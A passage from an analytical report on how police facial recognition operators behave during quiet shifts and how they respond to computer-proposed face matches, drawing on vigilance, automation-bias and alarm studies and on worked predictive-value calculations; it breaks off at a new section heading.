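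The video itself may explain some of the pattern. Everyone saw the clips in the same order, and in pilot tests four of the six behaviours in the middle half-hour were difficult, compared with three in each of the other half-hours. Participants also knew how long the video would last and could see a clock, which may have encouraged a final effort. But neither of these explains why only the specialists finished better than they started.

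### Fewer detections and fewer false alarms

No group raised more false alarms as the video went on, as we would expect if monotony made people readier to report something. Between the first half-hour and the second, the generalists' detections fell by 38 per cent and their false alarms by 42 per cent. A stricter criterion for reporting would reduce both, and so would looking away from the screen. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because calculating sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) requires a count of the occasions when nothing happened, and a continuous video doesn't divide into such occasions.

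This is evidence against the idea that a dull watch makes operators too eager, but it is weaker than it looks because Donald removed the most eager people from the sample. She excluded 26 of the 68 operators she tested, at least 23 of them because they raised too many false alarms on the video or in an earlier observation test. She thought they were guessing, which is a sensible reason to exclude them from a study of detection, but a study of eagerness would need to keep people who report a theft on almost no evidence. She excluded the other three for reasons such as falling asleep, which is a severe failure of vigilance.

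Seventeen of the 26 people excluded were generalists, so the results leave out more than half of the generalists. Those who remained still raised three times as many false alarms as the students. The specialists had about twice as much CCTV experience as the generalists, more of them had trained in surveillance skills, and the video resembled their own work. The results are therefore weak evidence that relying on alarms, as facial recognition operators also do, makes people poor observers.

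The watch was also much busier than a quiet facial recognition shift. A target behaviour appeared every five minutes on average, which Donald acknowledges is more often than in a real plant. Operators in Harlesden received an alert about once every two and a half hours.

### Visible disengagement

The assistants also noted when participants looked away, closed their eyes, fidgeted or had a glazed expression. Donald counted a period of disengagement when a participant showed these signs and made no response for several minutes in a row. Seventeen of the 73 participants had at least one such period in the first half-hour, 45 in the second and 36 in the third. Twenty-four never visibly disengaged, including 15 of the 29 specialists.

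Donald and Donald (2014), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, report that most participants alternated between paying attention and disengaging, and that disengagement was associated with lower detection rates. They interpret the alternation as an effort to manage limited attention. If so, an operator who looks away for a few minutes may be saving energy for later, although an alert could still come during that time.

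The link between disengagement and detection results partly from how disengagement was measured. Participants counted as disengaged only if they had reported nothing for several minutes, so they necessarily missed any behaviour that appeared during that time. The measure also didn't count people who sat still and daydreamed as disengaged. A camera recording of the participants, scored by someone who didn't know what they had reported, would have been better evidence.

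In interviews after the video, every student said they disliked the monotonous task, and some called it "torture". Some specialists said they had tried to work out what the people in the video were about to do, and one explained, "You look more intensely because you think you are not getting enough." A facial recognition operator who felt the same might start to see resemblances that weren't there. The specialists as a group did not show this problem, since their detections rose significantly in the last half-hour while their false alarms did not.

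### More screens and longer shifts

Research on CCTV has paid more attention to how much operators have to watch than to how long they go without seeing anything happen. Tickner and Poulton (1973), cited by Donald and Donald, studied people monitoring up to 16 artificial television pictures with a lot of movement. In *Human Factors of CCTV*, Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012) found that most publications recommend no more than 16 live images per operator. They also found support for frequent breaks, but thought there were too few field experiments to generalise from.

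*See no evil* (Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, 2017), a review of the difficulties operators face, cites control rooms where one person was responsible for as many as 175 cameras, and experiments in which performance fell when people monitored four scenes at once. More recent work suggests that the total amount of visual information matters more than the number of scenes, because a single crowded scene can be as hard to monitor as several sparse ones.

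Detection rates also depend heavily on how easy the target is to see. Donald cites experiments in which people noticed 91 per cent of staged city-centre incidents, such as the theft of a handbag, and 85 per cent of people carrying an open umbrella when nobody else had one. In another study in the diamond industry, people detected only 25 per cent of the target events. A facial recognition alert should be closer in visibility to the open umbrella than to a subtle target such as a two-second foot movement.

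The review by Hodgetts and colleagues also suggests what might happen when an alert interrupts an operator during another task. In a simulated military surveillance task, people looked around the display more quickly after an interruption but took longer to make decisions, and the delay lasted longer when their workload was high. But the reviewers think an interruption during a long watch might raise alertness. An alert after a lull could therefore make an operator more awake but still slow their first decision.

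These experiments were much shorter than many real shifts. Some control rooms schedule four 12-hour day shifts, two days off, and then four 12-hour night shifts. Other research has found that people perform worst between 1 and 7 a.m. An experiment with a 90-minute video can measure how attention changes during a single watch, but not how an operator performs in the tenth hour of a third consecutive night shift.

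### A system that displays its confidence

Automated alerts could help operators by reducing how much they have to search. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, simulated a system that helped people detect and track targets and gave them different levels of information about its confidence. They measured how much people relied on the system, how demanding they found the work, and how well they did on a second task at the same time, which is a sign of how much mental capacity the first task left free.

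When the confidence information was reliable, people had a significantly lower workload and significantly more spare capacity. The findings in the study's abstract do not include how often people accepted wrong alerts or whether they relied more on the system over time.

Lower workload could be good or bad for an operator's judgement. One operator might accept alerts readily when the system's confidence is high and examine the images carefully when it is low. Another might stop comparing the images altogether. Both would find the work easier, but only the second would show automation bias.

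An operator on a quiet shift already has plenty of spare mental capacity. It is difficult to get them to use it when an alert arrives, and a confidence display might even discourage them from doing so by making the answer seem obvious.

It would also be hard for facial recognition systems to provide reliable confidence information. A similarity score is not a probability, so a force would have to record how often alerts with each score turned out to be right. Its figures would be biased if it left out the alerts that operators rejected, and the relationship between score and accuracy could change with a new camera, watchlist or crowd. A screen that displayed "90 per cent confident" without such records to support it might be worse than a bare score, because the operator would have more reason to believe it.

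### Alerts about the operator's own attention

Automation can also warn operators when they seem to have stopped watching. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, tested a tool called Scantracker in the operations centre at Quebec City's airport. Operators wore a headset that tracked their eyes and could display notifications over their view of the room. The software marked neglected cameras with flashing yellow chevrons and warned operators who had looked at one camera for too long. If their eye movements suggested declining vigilance, it showed a picture of a clipboard and a coffee cup to encourage them to close their eyes for ten seconds.

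Four operators used the tool in 13 sessions, and another six worked without it in 12. The sessions lasted just over an hour on average. The groups depended on work shifts rather than random assignment, and for security reasons the researchers could not intervene while operators were working. They therefore did not measure whether the tool helped operators detect incidents.

Perceived workload was similar with and without the tool. Operators rated their own performance at 6.2 out of 10 with it and 9.4 without, but the difference varied so much between people that the evidence was inconclusive. On average, they rated the usefulness of the notifications about neglected cameras at 4.0 out of 10, the vigilance warnings at 3.6 and the warnings about staring at one camera at 2.3. One operator said the tool was a useful reminder to watch the cameras. Another found it harder to concentrate on paperwork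 because they were "constantly waiting for other notifications".

Earlier simulator tests also give little reason to expect better detection. Tremblay and colleagues tested Scantracker in 2018 in a simulation where people watched for fires, fights and other incidents. Those who used it spent less time searching the screens but detected no more incidents than people without it. A similar tool did help people supervising several search-and-rescue vehicles. It put a red frame around the map they had neglected most, and they rescued more targets, especially when monitoring more than six vehicles.

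Scantracker could help during a lull if it got an operator to look back at the screen before an alert arrived. However, its notifications prompt operators to look at neglected cameras and don't identify anyone. Operators can follow them without believing anything about the people on camera, so the tests cannot show whether a quiet shift makes people more willing to accept a computer's mistaken match.

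### Inserted test targets

A force could also break up a quiet shift by giving operators test alerts. Airports use a similar method in baggage screening, called *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or other threat into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener has to report it without knowing whether it is real. This gives screeners more targets to find, and the software can show them which ones they missed.

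The method of inserting test targets grew out of factory inspection, where researchers in the 1960s put faulty items on the production line to see whether inspectors noticed them. Donald reports that early studies found only limited benefits. In a later simulation with sonar operators, people detected more signals when the inserted signals came with feedback.

Inserting target images into CCTV footage has not improved detection of real events. In 2003 Andrew, Landgrebe and Donald tested this in a surveillance task lasting three hours and 49 minutes, with three short breaks. The inserted images were simple shapes and figures of people, some in postures associated with theft. After the first 70 minutes, people who saw the images had detected about as many real events as those who didn't. They did slightly better after the next 70 minutes and slightly worse by the end, but none of the differences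 was significant.

In her diamond-plant experiment, Donald tested whether more realistic images would work better. One group saw 12 shapes and objects, such as a circle or a fish. Another saw 12 photographs of models in work clothes performing the four target behaviours. Each image stayed on the screen for four seconds. A third group watched the video without inserted images.

Participants noticed well over 80 per cent of the inserted images, but the images did not help them find the 18 real behaviours. They detected an average of 9.3 with realistic photographs, 8.5 with shapes and 9.3 with neither. Noticing the inserted images was almost unrelated to noticing real behaviours (a correlation of 0.08). A manager who used such images to test whether operators were alert would therefore learn little about whether they would spot a theft.

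The realistic photographs may have made some people too ready to raise an alarm. Generalists who saw them raised about 13 false alarms per half-hour, compared with six among those who saw no inserted images and four among those who saw shapes. Such eagerness could lead to a wrongful stop. However, only three generalists saw the photographs, and neither the students nor the specialists showed a similar effect.

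Donald did not tell participants whether they had found the targets, so her results don't rule out that such feedback helps. In facial recognition, test alerts triggered by volunteers could give operators the feedback they otherwise lack on matches they reject. These alerts would also require operators to compare two faces, whereas participants in Donald's experiment only had to notice an inserted photograph.

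However, the mix of correct and wrong test alerts would matter. Suppose an operator normally receives four alerts in a shift, two of them correct, and the force adds 12 test alerts from volunteers who are on the watchlist. Fourteen of the 16 alerts are now correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the operator's best response is to demand much less evidence, lowering β from 1 to about 0.14. The operator from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 2, would then accept about 98 per cent of true matches and 49 per cent of wrong ones, instead of 84 and 16 per cent.

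Real operators might not adjust that far, but the example shows how a measure meant to keep them alert could lead them to stop more people by mistake. Test alerts would need to include wrong matches in about the same proportion as real alerts. Otherwise, operators would learn a standard that fits the tests better than it fits real alerts.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies described here reports combining a long quiet watch, an automated alert and a known wrong match. The diamond-plant experiments had long watches, but participants had to find the events themselves. Dadashi and colleagues simulated an automated system, but their reported findings concern workload and spare capacity, not whether operators accept wrong alerts after a wait. In the Scantracker tests, operators received alerts about their own lapses of attention and had no matches to judge.

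Researchers could adapt Donald's method to fill the gap. Participants could watch a video of a street while simulated facial recognition software raised two alerts, one after an hour without any and the other after a few minutes. Half of the alerts would be wrong. To keep practice from favouring either condition, half of the participants would have the long wait first. The researchers would record whether each person accepted each match and how long the decision took.

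If each participant judged one alert after each kind of wait, the experiment would need about 160 people to reach the 160 alerts per condition estimated earlier. Donald tested fewer than half that many working operators, and she expected difficulty getting access to more organisations. Students would be easier to recruit, but her results suggest they would be poor substitutes, because their performance declined over the watch while specialists did better at the end than at the start.

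## Whether a reviewer can reject a wrong match the computer proposes

Face-matching experiments don't include long quiet periods, but they do test how people respond when a computer wrongly labels two faces as a match. Human review protects a passer-by only if the reviewer can see that the faces differ and is willing to say so after the software has paired them. A police force needs better face-matchers if its reviewers can't see the difference, but if they are good at matching faces and defer to the software anyway, it needs to change what it shows them and when.

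### A shortcut in judgement

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a shortcut in which people use a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves. They can then make an error of omission, by failing to act because the computer gave no warning, or an error of commission, by following wrong advice, as when an operator accepts a wrong match.

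In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked this shortcut to attention. They argued that people check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention, and that someone can look at contrary evidence without taking it in. They reported automation bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

The theory supports two opposite predictions about an operator on a quiet shift. Someone with nothing else to do has attention to spare and should check a match more carefully than a busy colleague. But after hours of waiting, the operator may be tired or thinking about something else, which makes it more tempting to accept the computer's match without checking it. The face-matching experiments described here can't show which prediction is right, because they varied the computer's advice, the instructions and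 the viewing time, but not how tired or idle people were.

### Telling lookalikes apart

The Australian Passport Office uses face-search software to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and displays the most similar faces. A staff member then decides whether any of them is the applicant.

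White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people review the matches that software proposes for real passport photographs. The software searched more than a million images and returned eight faces for each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had up to 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that none of the eight matched.

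The 48 untrained participants got 47.6 per cent of the lists right. The 24 passport staff who checked about 60 such lists a day at work did no better, at 48.1 per cent. Answering "none of them" every time would have scored 50 per cent. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1 per cent.

The examiners did better because they were better at telling faces apart, not because they were more cautious, since the three groups' criterion scores did not differ significantly. Examiners picked a wrong face less often than the others but were just as likely to miss the applicant. They may have had more natural ability, more training or more feedback from colleagues, but it isn't clear which of these made them better. Length of service didn't predict accuracy in either group of passport staff, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. White and colleagues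 therefore recommend testing staff and choosing those who match faces well.

An earlier experiment comes closer to what officers do when they meet a matched person in the street. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and again experience made no difference.

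The passport lists were harder to judge than a single alert in some ways, because participants had to consider eight faces and the earlier photographs of adult applicants were nearly ten years old on average. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often a police operator would be wrong, but they help explain why software mistakes are hard to spot.

In a 1999 experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues, people compared a face with ten photographs that researchers had chosen, and were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The students in White's study were wrong 55 per cent of the time with adult applicants. Ageing explains part of the difference, but it should matter only when the list includes the applicant's old photograph, and people also did badly when that photograph was missing. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds closer lookalikes than a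 researcher can find in a small one.

Participants were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52 per cent) than with white ones (48 per cent), an unexpected result that fits this explanation. White and colleagues suggest the difference may have arisen because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software more faces from which to find a close double for a white applicant.

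A London watchlist is much smaller than a passport database, but a large crowd provides many more chances of a close resemblance. The Harlesden deployment had nearly 6,000 faces to check against about 16,800 watchlist entries, which would have meant about 100 million comparisons. Any wrong match would have been one of the most similar pairs among them.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that people and software partly agree on how alike two faces look. People's similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the software's for pairs that showed the same person and 0.43 for pairs that did not, though the second figure comes from only 16 pairs. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that people and software tend to go wrong on the same faces. A reviewer can therefore catch some errors, such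 as the London match between a passer-by and a much older woman, but will often struggle with the pairs that misled the software.

### What happens when the screen reads "same"

Two sets of experiments tested whether showing people a verdict changes what they see in a pair of faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed groups of 30 students 210 pairs of faces, 195 of which matched. Every pair had a coloured label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved", like the displays that staff use to supervise automatic passport gates. Sixty per cent of the labels were correct, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent read "unresolved". They told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

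Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave a paper test to 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed results from 343. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces, half matching. Some saw no verdict, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and the researchers told them that either a computer or a human had made the decision. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one verdict and half saw the other, so the verdicts carried no real information.

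The table arranges the results by the label people saw. The d′ and c values for the students are new calculations from the group averages, so they are approximate.

| Participants and label | Matching pairs called "same" (H) | Mismatching pairs called "same" (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students told to ignore labels: "same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| "Unresolved" | 76% | 37% | 1.04 | −0.19 |
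| "Different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Students told to check labels: "same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| Maryland volunteers: "same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | +0.05 |
| No verdict | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | +0.16 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | +0.27 |

In all three groups, people who saw "same" accepted more matching pairs and more mismatching ones than people who saw "different". Their criterion shifted, but their sensitivity changed little. This counts against the idea that labels draw attention away from the faces, because distracted people should become worse at telling faces apart. People still compared the faces but needed less evidence to accept a match after seeing "same". This is a milder failing than the one Mosier and Skitka described, because the label influenced people's judgement without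 replacing it.

A live facial recognition operator never receives an alert that reads "different", so the more relevant comparison is between "same" and no verdict, for which the evidence is weaker. In Maryland, people accepted 19 per cent of mismatching pairs shown with no verdict and 25 per cent of those labelled "same", but the margins of error overlap. The students who tried to ignore the labels did not do significantly worse with a wrong label than with an unresolved one. The difference was clear only among the students who checked the labels, who accepted 31 per cent of mismatching pairs with an unresolved label and 52 per cent of those labelled "same". Each of these students saw only three mismatching pairs labelled "same", but their instructions were the closest to what police forces ask of an operator.

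Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment tested how wrong labels affect people who have come to trust a system. None of the first 140 pairs had a wrong label, and students learned after each of the first 70 whether they had been right. Some of the last 70 pairs had wrong labels. Students were 39 percentage points less accurate on mismatching pairs with a wrong label than on those with a correct one, compared with 22 points in the second experiment.

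This larger gap suggests that people find it harder to correct a system that has usually been right. But each student saw only one mismatching pair labelled "same" in the last block, so there were only 30 judgements of such pairs to compare. Fysh and Bindemann had measured students' general drift towards answering "same person" in 2017. That drift could also have lowered accuracy on mismatching pairs late in the session, but it would not explain why the label made such a difference.

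Following a computer's verdict can be reasonable. Nearly all of the students' pairs matched, so 39 out of every 40 "same" labels were correct, and a student would have done very well by accepting them all. The "different" labels also swayed students, even though they were wrong 13 times out of 16. They are the better evidence of automation bias, if that means giving a computer more weight than it deserves. The Maryland verdicts were right only half of the time and so deserved no weight, but the volunteers could not have known that.

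The Maryland volunteers also followed human verdicts about as readily as computer ones. Seeing "same" rather than "different" raised acceptance of mismatching pairs by 8.7 percentage points when the verdict supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a person, although 18 per cent of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8 per cent for computers. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept an existing answer. A second operator who hears a colleague say "yes" would be open to the same influence.

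### Scores and criminal records

Along with the match, an alert may show operators a similarity score and the reason the listed person is wanted. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of both kinds of information on 149 people recruited online. Participants compared a surveillance picture of a criminal with three faces that software had supposedly found, and chose which, if any, was the culprit. None of the three was the culprit, so anyone who picked a face accused an innocent person.

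In one task, each of the three faces received a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84 at random. People rated the face with the top score as more similar to the culprit (4.2 on a seven-point scale) than those with the middle (3.6) and lowest (3.2) scores. But the scores did not affect whom they picked. The 110 people who chose somebody split about evenly among the three scores.

In the other task, the random information was biographical. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when this crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51 per cent picked the man linked to similar crimes, 26 per cent picked the man who had been in prison, and 23 per cent picked the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

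The two tasks don't establish that a criminal record sways people and a score doesn't, because they also used different faces. The faces were white in the task with scores and black in the task with criminal records, and most participants were white, so the second task may have been harder for them. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a short check of what they had seen. Because every face was a wrong match, it is also impossible to tell whether the information changed participants' sensitivity or their criterion.

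The result is still a problem for police watchlists, because almost everyone on them is listed for a reason that could suggest guilt. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and background details until the reviewer has recorded an answer, then noting any change of mind. A live operator could do this in a moment. The software's decision is harder to hide, because the alert itself shows that the computer has found a match.

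Mueller and colleagues reached a different view about scores. They showed people living in London 160 pairs of faces, 10 per cent of which were mismatches. Participants judged each pair alone, then saw the output of a real algorithm and judged it again. The algorithm made no mistakes on these faces, and the researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in previous tests. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

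People who saw scores and people who saw only the verdict became equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but the verdict-only group had a lower criterion for calling a pair a match and missed more of the mismatches. People who saw scores changed their answers less when a score was close to the threshold, so they were using the score to judge how sure to be. People who saw only the verdict became more confident about both easy and difficult pairs. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing the score.

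Seeing the verdict did not clearly make people readier to say "match" than they would have been without computer advice. A third group judged the same pairs without advice, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the people who saw verdicts. The people who saw scores, however, were stricter than the third group.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of scores. Mueller's were real and came from an algorithm that separated the pairs perfectly, whereas Stewart and Kukucka's were random, so any influence they had was harmful. A police system's scores fall somewhere in between. They can show an operator that a match only just reached the threshold, but a high score for two lookalikes may lead the operator to count the same resemblance twice, once from the faces and once from the score. If operators recorded an answer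 before seeing the score, they would still learn that a match was marginal and would be less likely to double count.

### People who overrule a correct system

Reviewers don't simply obey the computer, since they reject some of its correct matches. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students rejected 15 per cent of the matching pairs that carried a correct label. Nobody in Mueller's study got every pair right, although copying the algorithm would have given them a perfect score.

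Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, described the human operator as "a limiting factor". In five experiments, they gave people advice based on a real algorithm and introduced errors by reversing some of its closest decisions. The advice was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and most people became more accurate with it, but on average they did much worse than the system alone. They let many of its errors through and overruled many of its correct decisions, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data and compared the results with statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgements. According to Mueller and colleagues, the results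 fit some of the least efficient models.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that was 92.3 per cent accurate, and then answered again. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. On the six pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell because they changed correct answers to agree with it.

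When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer on 33 per cent of the pairs where they had first been guessing and on 7 per cent of those where they had felt certain. An operator who sees a definite difference between two faces, such as a missing mole, should therefore be fairly resistant to a wrong match. With a close lookalike, the operator is less likely to feel certain and so more likely to accept the wrong match.

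People changed their answers more often when they had less time to look, but they were not significantly more likely to accept the system's errors. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44 per cent from their first answers with two seconds of viewing, 45 per cent with five and 31 per cent with ten. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People also had unlimited time to answer, whereas an operator has to decide quickly if a suspect is walking towards the station.

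A reviewer who gives the computer moderate weight and isn't good at comparing faces will sometimes follow it when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Telling this reviewer to be more sceptical or more trusting would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the only way to reduce both is for the reviewer to get better at judging whether two faces belong to the same person.

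Better face-matchers seem to make better use of the computer's advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, another study of assisted matching, found that people who performed well with a system's help tended to be accurate without it. In Mueller's study, people who were more accurate on their own also achieved a larger share of their possible improvement. Howard and colleagues cite evidence that super-recognisers have higher sensitivity and a stricter criterion on difficult pairs, which would suit them to judging lookalikes. But skill doesn't guarantee resistance to suggestion. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search, and professional examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top.

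Even a mediocre reviewer can be useful. One who performed like Fysh and Bindemann's second group would reject 48 of every 100 wrong matches, but also 15 of every 100 correct ones. The officers in London accepted every alert at first and later rejected nearly half, which showed that people can also learn to overrule a system during real deployments. They had seen colleagues go after the wrong people because of its alerts, whereas most of the laboratory participants never found out when they had been wrong to trust the computer.

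### From hundreds of pairs to one alert

These experiments resemble an operator's work more closely than the studies of drift did, because participants saw a computer's result as well as two faces. But most participants still judged pair after pair with no wait in between. Howard's volunteers made only 12 decisions, which is closer to the number made on a quiet shift, but they made them within about 15 minutes.

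The number of decisions matters because some effects build up with practice. In Mueller's study, the criterion of people who saw bare verdicts dropped quickly over roughly the first 40 pairs. It dropped even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict on a pair, so the earlier verdicts had changed how they judged later faces. An operator who receives two alerts a shift would take 20 shifts to see 40 alerts, and would have time between alerts to forget, hear how the stops ended or talk to colleagues. It is unknown whether a habit of agreeing would form under those conditions.

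The operator may also have better evidence than the participants did. Staff in a control van can judge the person's height and build from the video, ask a colleague, or have an officer check up close. But the camera image may be poor, the person is moving away, and a mistake affects a real stranger. Ordinary police staff may not differ much from the volunteers in skill, since White's passport staff performed about as well as untrained people, but they could well differ in how much they trust the system and fear letting someone go.

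To find out whether a lull strengthens automation bias, researchers would have to include face pairs without a computer's verdict in the comparison of long and short waits proposed earlier. If operators accepted more wrong matches after a long wait whether or not they saw a verdict, the wait would have changed how they judge faces in general. If they accepted more only when they saw the computer's verdict, the wait would have made them rely more on the software.

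## How often alerts are wrong, and what follows from acting on one

A reviewer who accepts half of all wrong matches might cause dozens of mistaken stops in one deployment and none in another, because the total also depends on how many wrong matches the software produces. Researchers choose that number in laboratory studies, but on the street it depends on the software, the size of the crowd and how many wanted people walk past.

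### Few alerts or few correct ones

Rare alerts are not necessarily wrong. A system's *predictive value* is the share of its alerts that are correct, however infrequent those alerts are.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software raises an alert for nine of those ten. It also raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 other faces, or about ten in total. Nine of the 19 alerts are correct, so the predictive value is 47 per cent. An alert arrives about every three minutes if the crowd passes in one hour, and about every half-hour if it passes in ten. The predictive value is 47 per cent in both cases.

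If an operator accepts 90 per cent of the correct alerts and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, officers try to stop about eight people who are on the list and five who aren't, so 38 per cent of the stops are wrong. If a lull raises the operator's acceptance of wrong alerts to 80 per cent, officers try to stop eight people who aren't on the list instead of five, and half of the stops are wrong.

Better software makes the same change in the operator matter much less. The table repeats the calculation with one false alert per 100,000 faces.

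| False alerts | Predictive value | Wrong stops if the operator accepts 50% of wrong alerts | Wrong stops if the operator accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 faces | 47% | 38% | 50% |
| One per 100,000 faces | 90% | 6% | 9% |

A short formula separates the software's contribution from the operator's. With H and F again standing for the shares of true and wrong matches that the operator accepts:

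correct stops ÷ wrong stops = (correct alerts ÷ wrong alerts) × (H ÷ F)

In the first row, there are 1.62 correct stops for every wrong one (9/10 × 0.9/0.5). Raising F from 50 to 80 per cent always divides this ratio by 1.6, but the number of wrong stops it adds depends on the software: three per 100,000 faces with the weaker software and about one per 330,000 with the better.

For simplicity, the example keeps H at 90 per cent after the lull. If the operator's sensitivity (d′) stayed the same and only the criterion fell, H would rise to about 98 per cent, and 47 per cent of the stops would be wrong rather than 50 per cent.

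Predictive value also falls when fewer wanted people walk past. If none of the ten had turned up, every alert would have been wrong, even with the better software. Something similar happened at London's railway stations between February and July 2026. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces over 18 deployments and received one alert, which was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The error rate was very low, at one mistake in more than half a million faces, but the predictive value was zero.

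### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

Designers of other warning systems faced the same problem decades ago. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often has a low predictive value (the share of warnings that are true), because the danger is so rare that a few false alarms can outnumber the true ones. In their laboratory tests, people responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were true.

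People may also stop responding to some alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so people whose alarms were right half of the time responded to about half of them. Most of the others responded to all or to none.

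Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when the alarm is the only evidence. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while someone who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. A facial recognition operator can do better than either by comparing the two faces on the screen and rejecting the pairs that look least alike. Other experiments have found a weaker cry wolf effect when people can check the information behind an alarm.

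Operators can't learn from a quiet period whether alerts are usually true, because it contains no alerts, but it can affect what they do in the meantime. In 2004, Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, distinguished two responses. *Compliance* is acting when a warning appears, such as sending officers in response to a match. *Reliance* is not taking precautions while there is no warning, as when an operator reads a phone because the system is silent.

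Under Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, an operator can trust alerts too little and their absence too much. After a run of wrong stops, someone might doubt every match and still not watch the street between alerts. Compliance should depend mainly on predictive value, while reliance should depend on how often the software misses people. Operators rarely find that out, because a wanted person who passes without an alert looks like anyone else.

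The cry wolf effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined records of 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers were already watching the aircraft and had often changed a flight path before the alert sounded.

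Like those controllers, a facial recognition operator has something to check the alert against, but the operator can't anticipate the alert. The controllers had been following both aircraft, whereas the operator usually first sees the passer-by when the alert arrives. The operator therefore depends more on the alert, and past false alarms might have more effect.

Reducing false alarms isn't always worth the extra misses, either. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes a simulated flying task in which a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. The researchers concluded that extra false alarms could be justified because missing a danger was so serious. That conclusion applies poorly to street surveillance, because a false alarm briefly distracts a pilot, while a false facial recognition alert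 that the operator fails to catch affects a stranger.

### When nearly every alert is right

Highly reliable systems bring the opposite problem, because people who have never seen the automation fail may not notice when it does. In a 1996 study by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, participants carried out simulated flight tasks for 30 minutes while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The system failed to deal with one fault, and fewer people noticed when this happened in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

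This study comes closer than most to the situation of an operator who has stopped expecting mistakes. Half an hour on watch was enough to make a difference, even though nothing had gone wrong. But participants made an error of omission, failing to notice that the automation had done nothing. An operator who accepts a wrong match has the evidence on the screen and a message drawing attention to it. The tasks also kept participants busy, so the result is little evidence of how idleness affects operators.

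London operators now use a highly reliable system of this kind. In the first eight months of 2026, about one in every 187 alerts they received was wrong, according to the force's own register. With nearly ten alerts per deployment on average, an operator would see a wrong one about once in 19 deployments. The greater danger for that operator is that checking comes to seem pointless after a long run of correct matches, rather than that false alarms cause distrust.

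### What police forces now report

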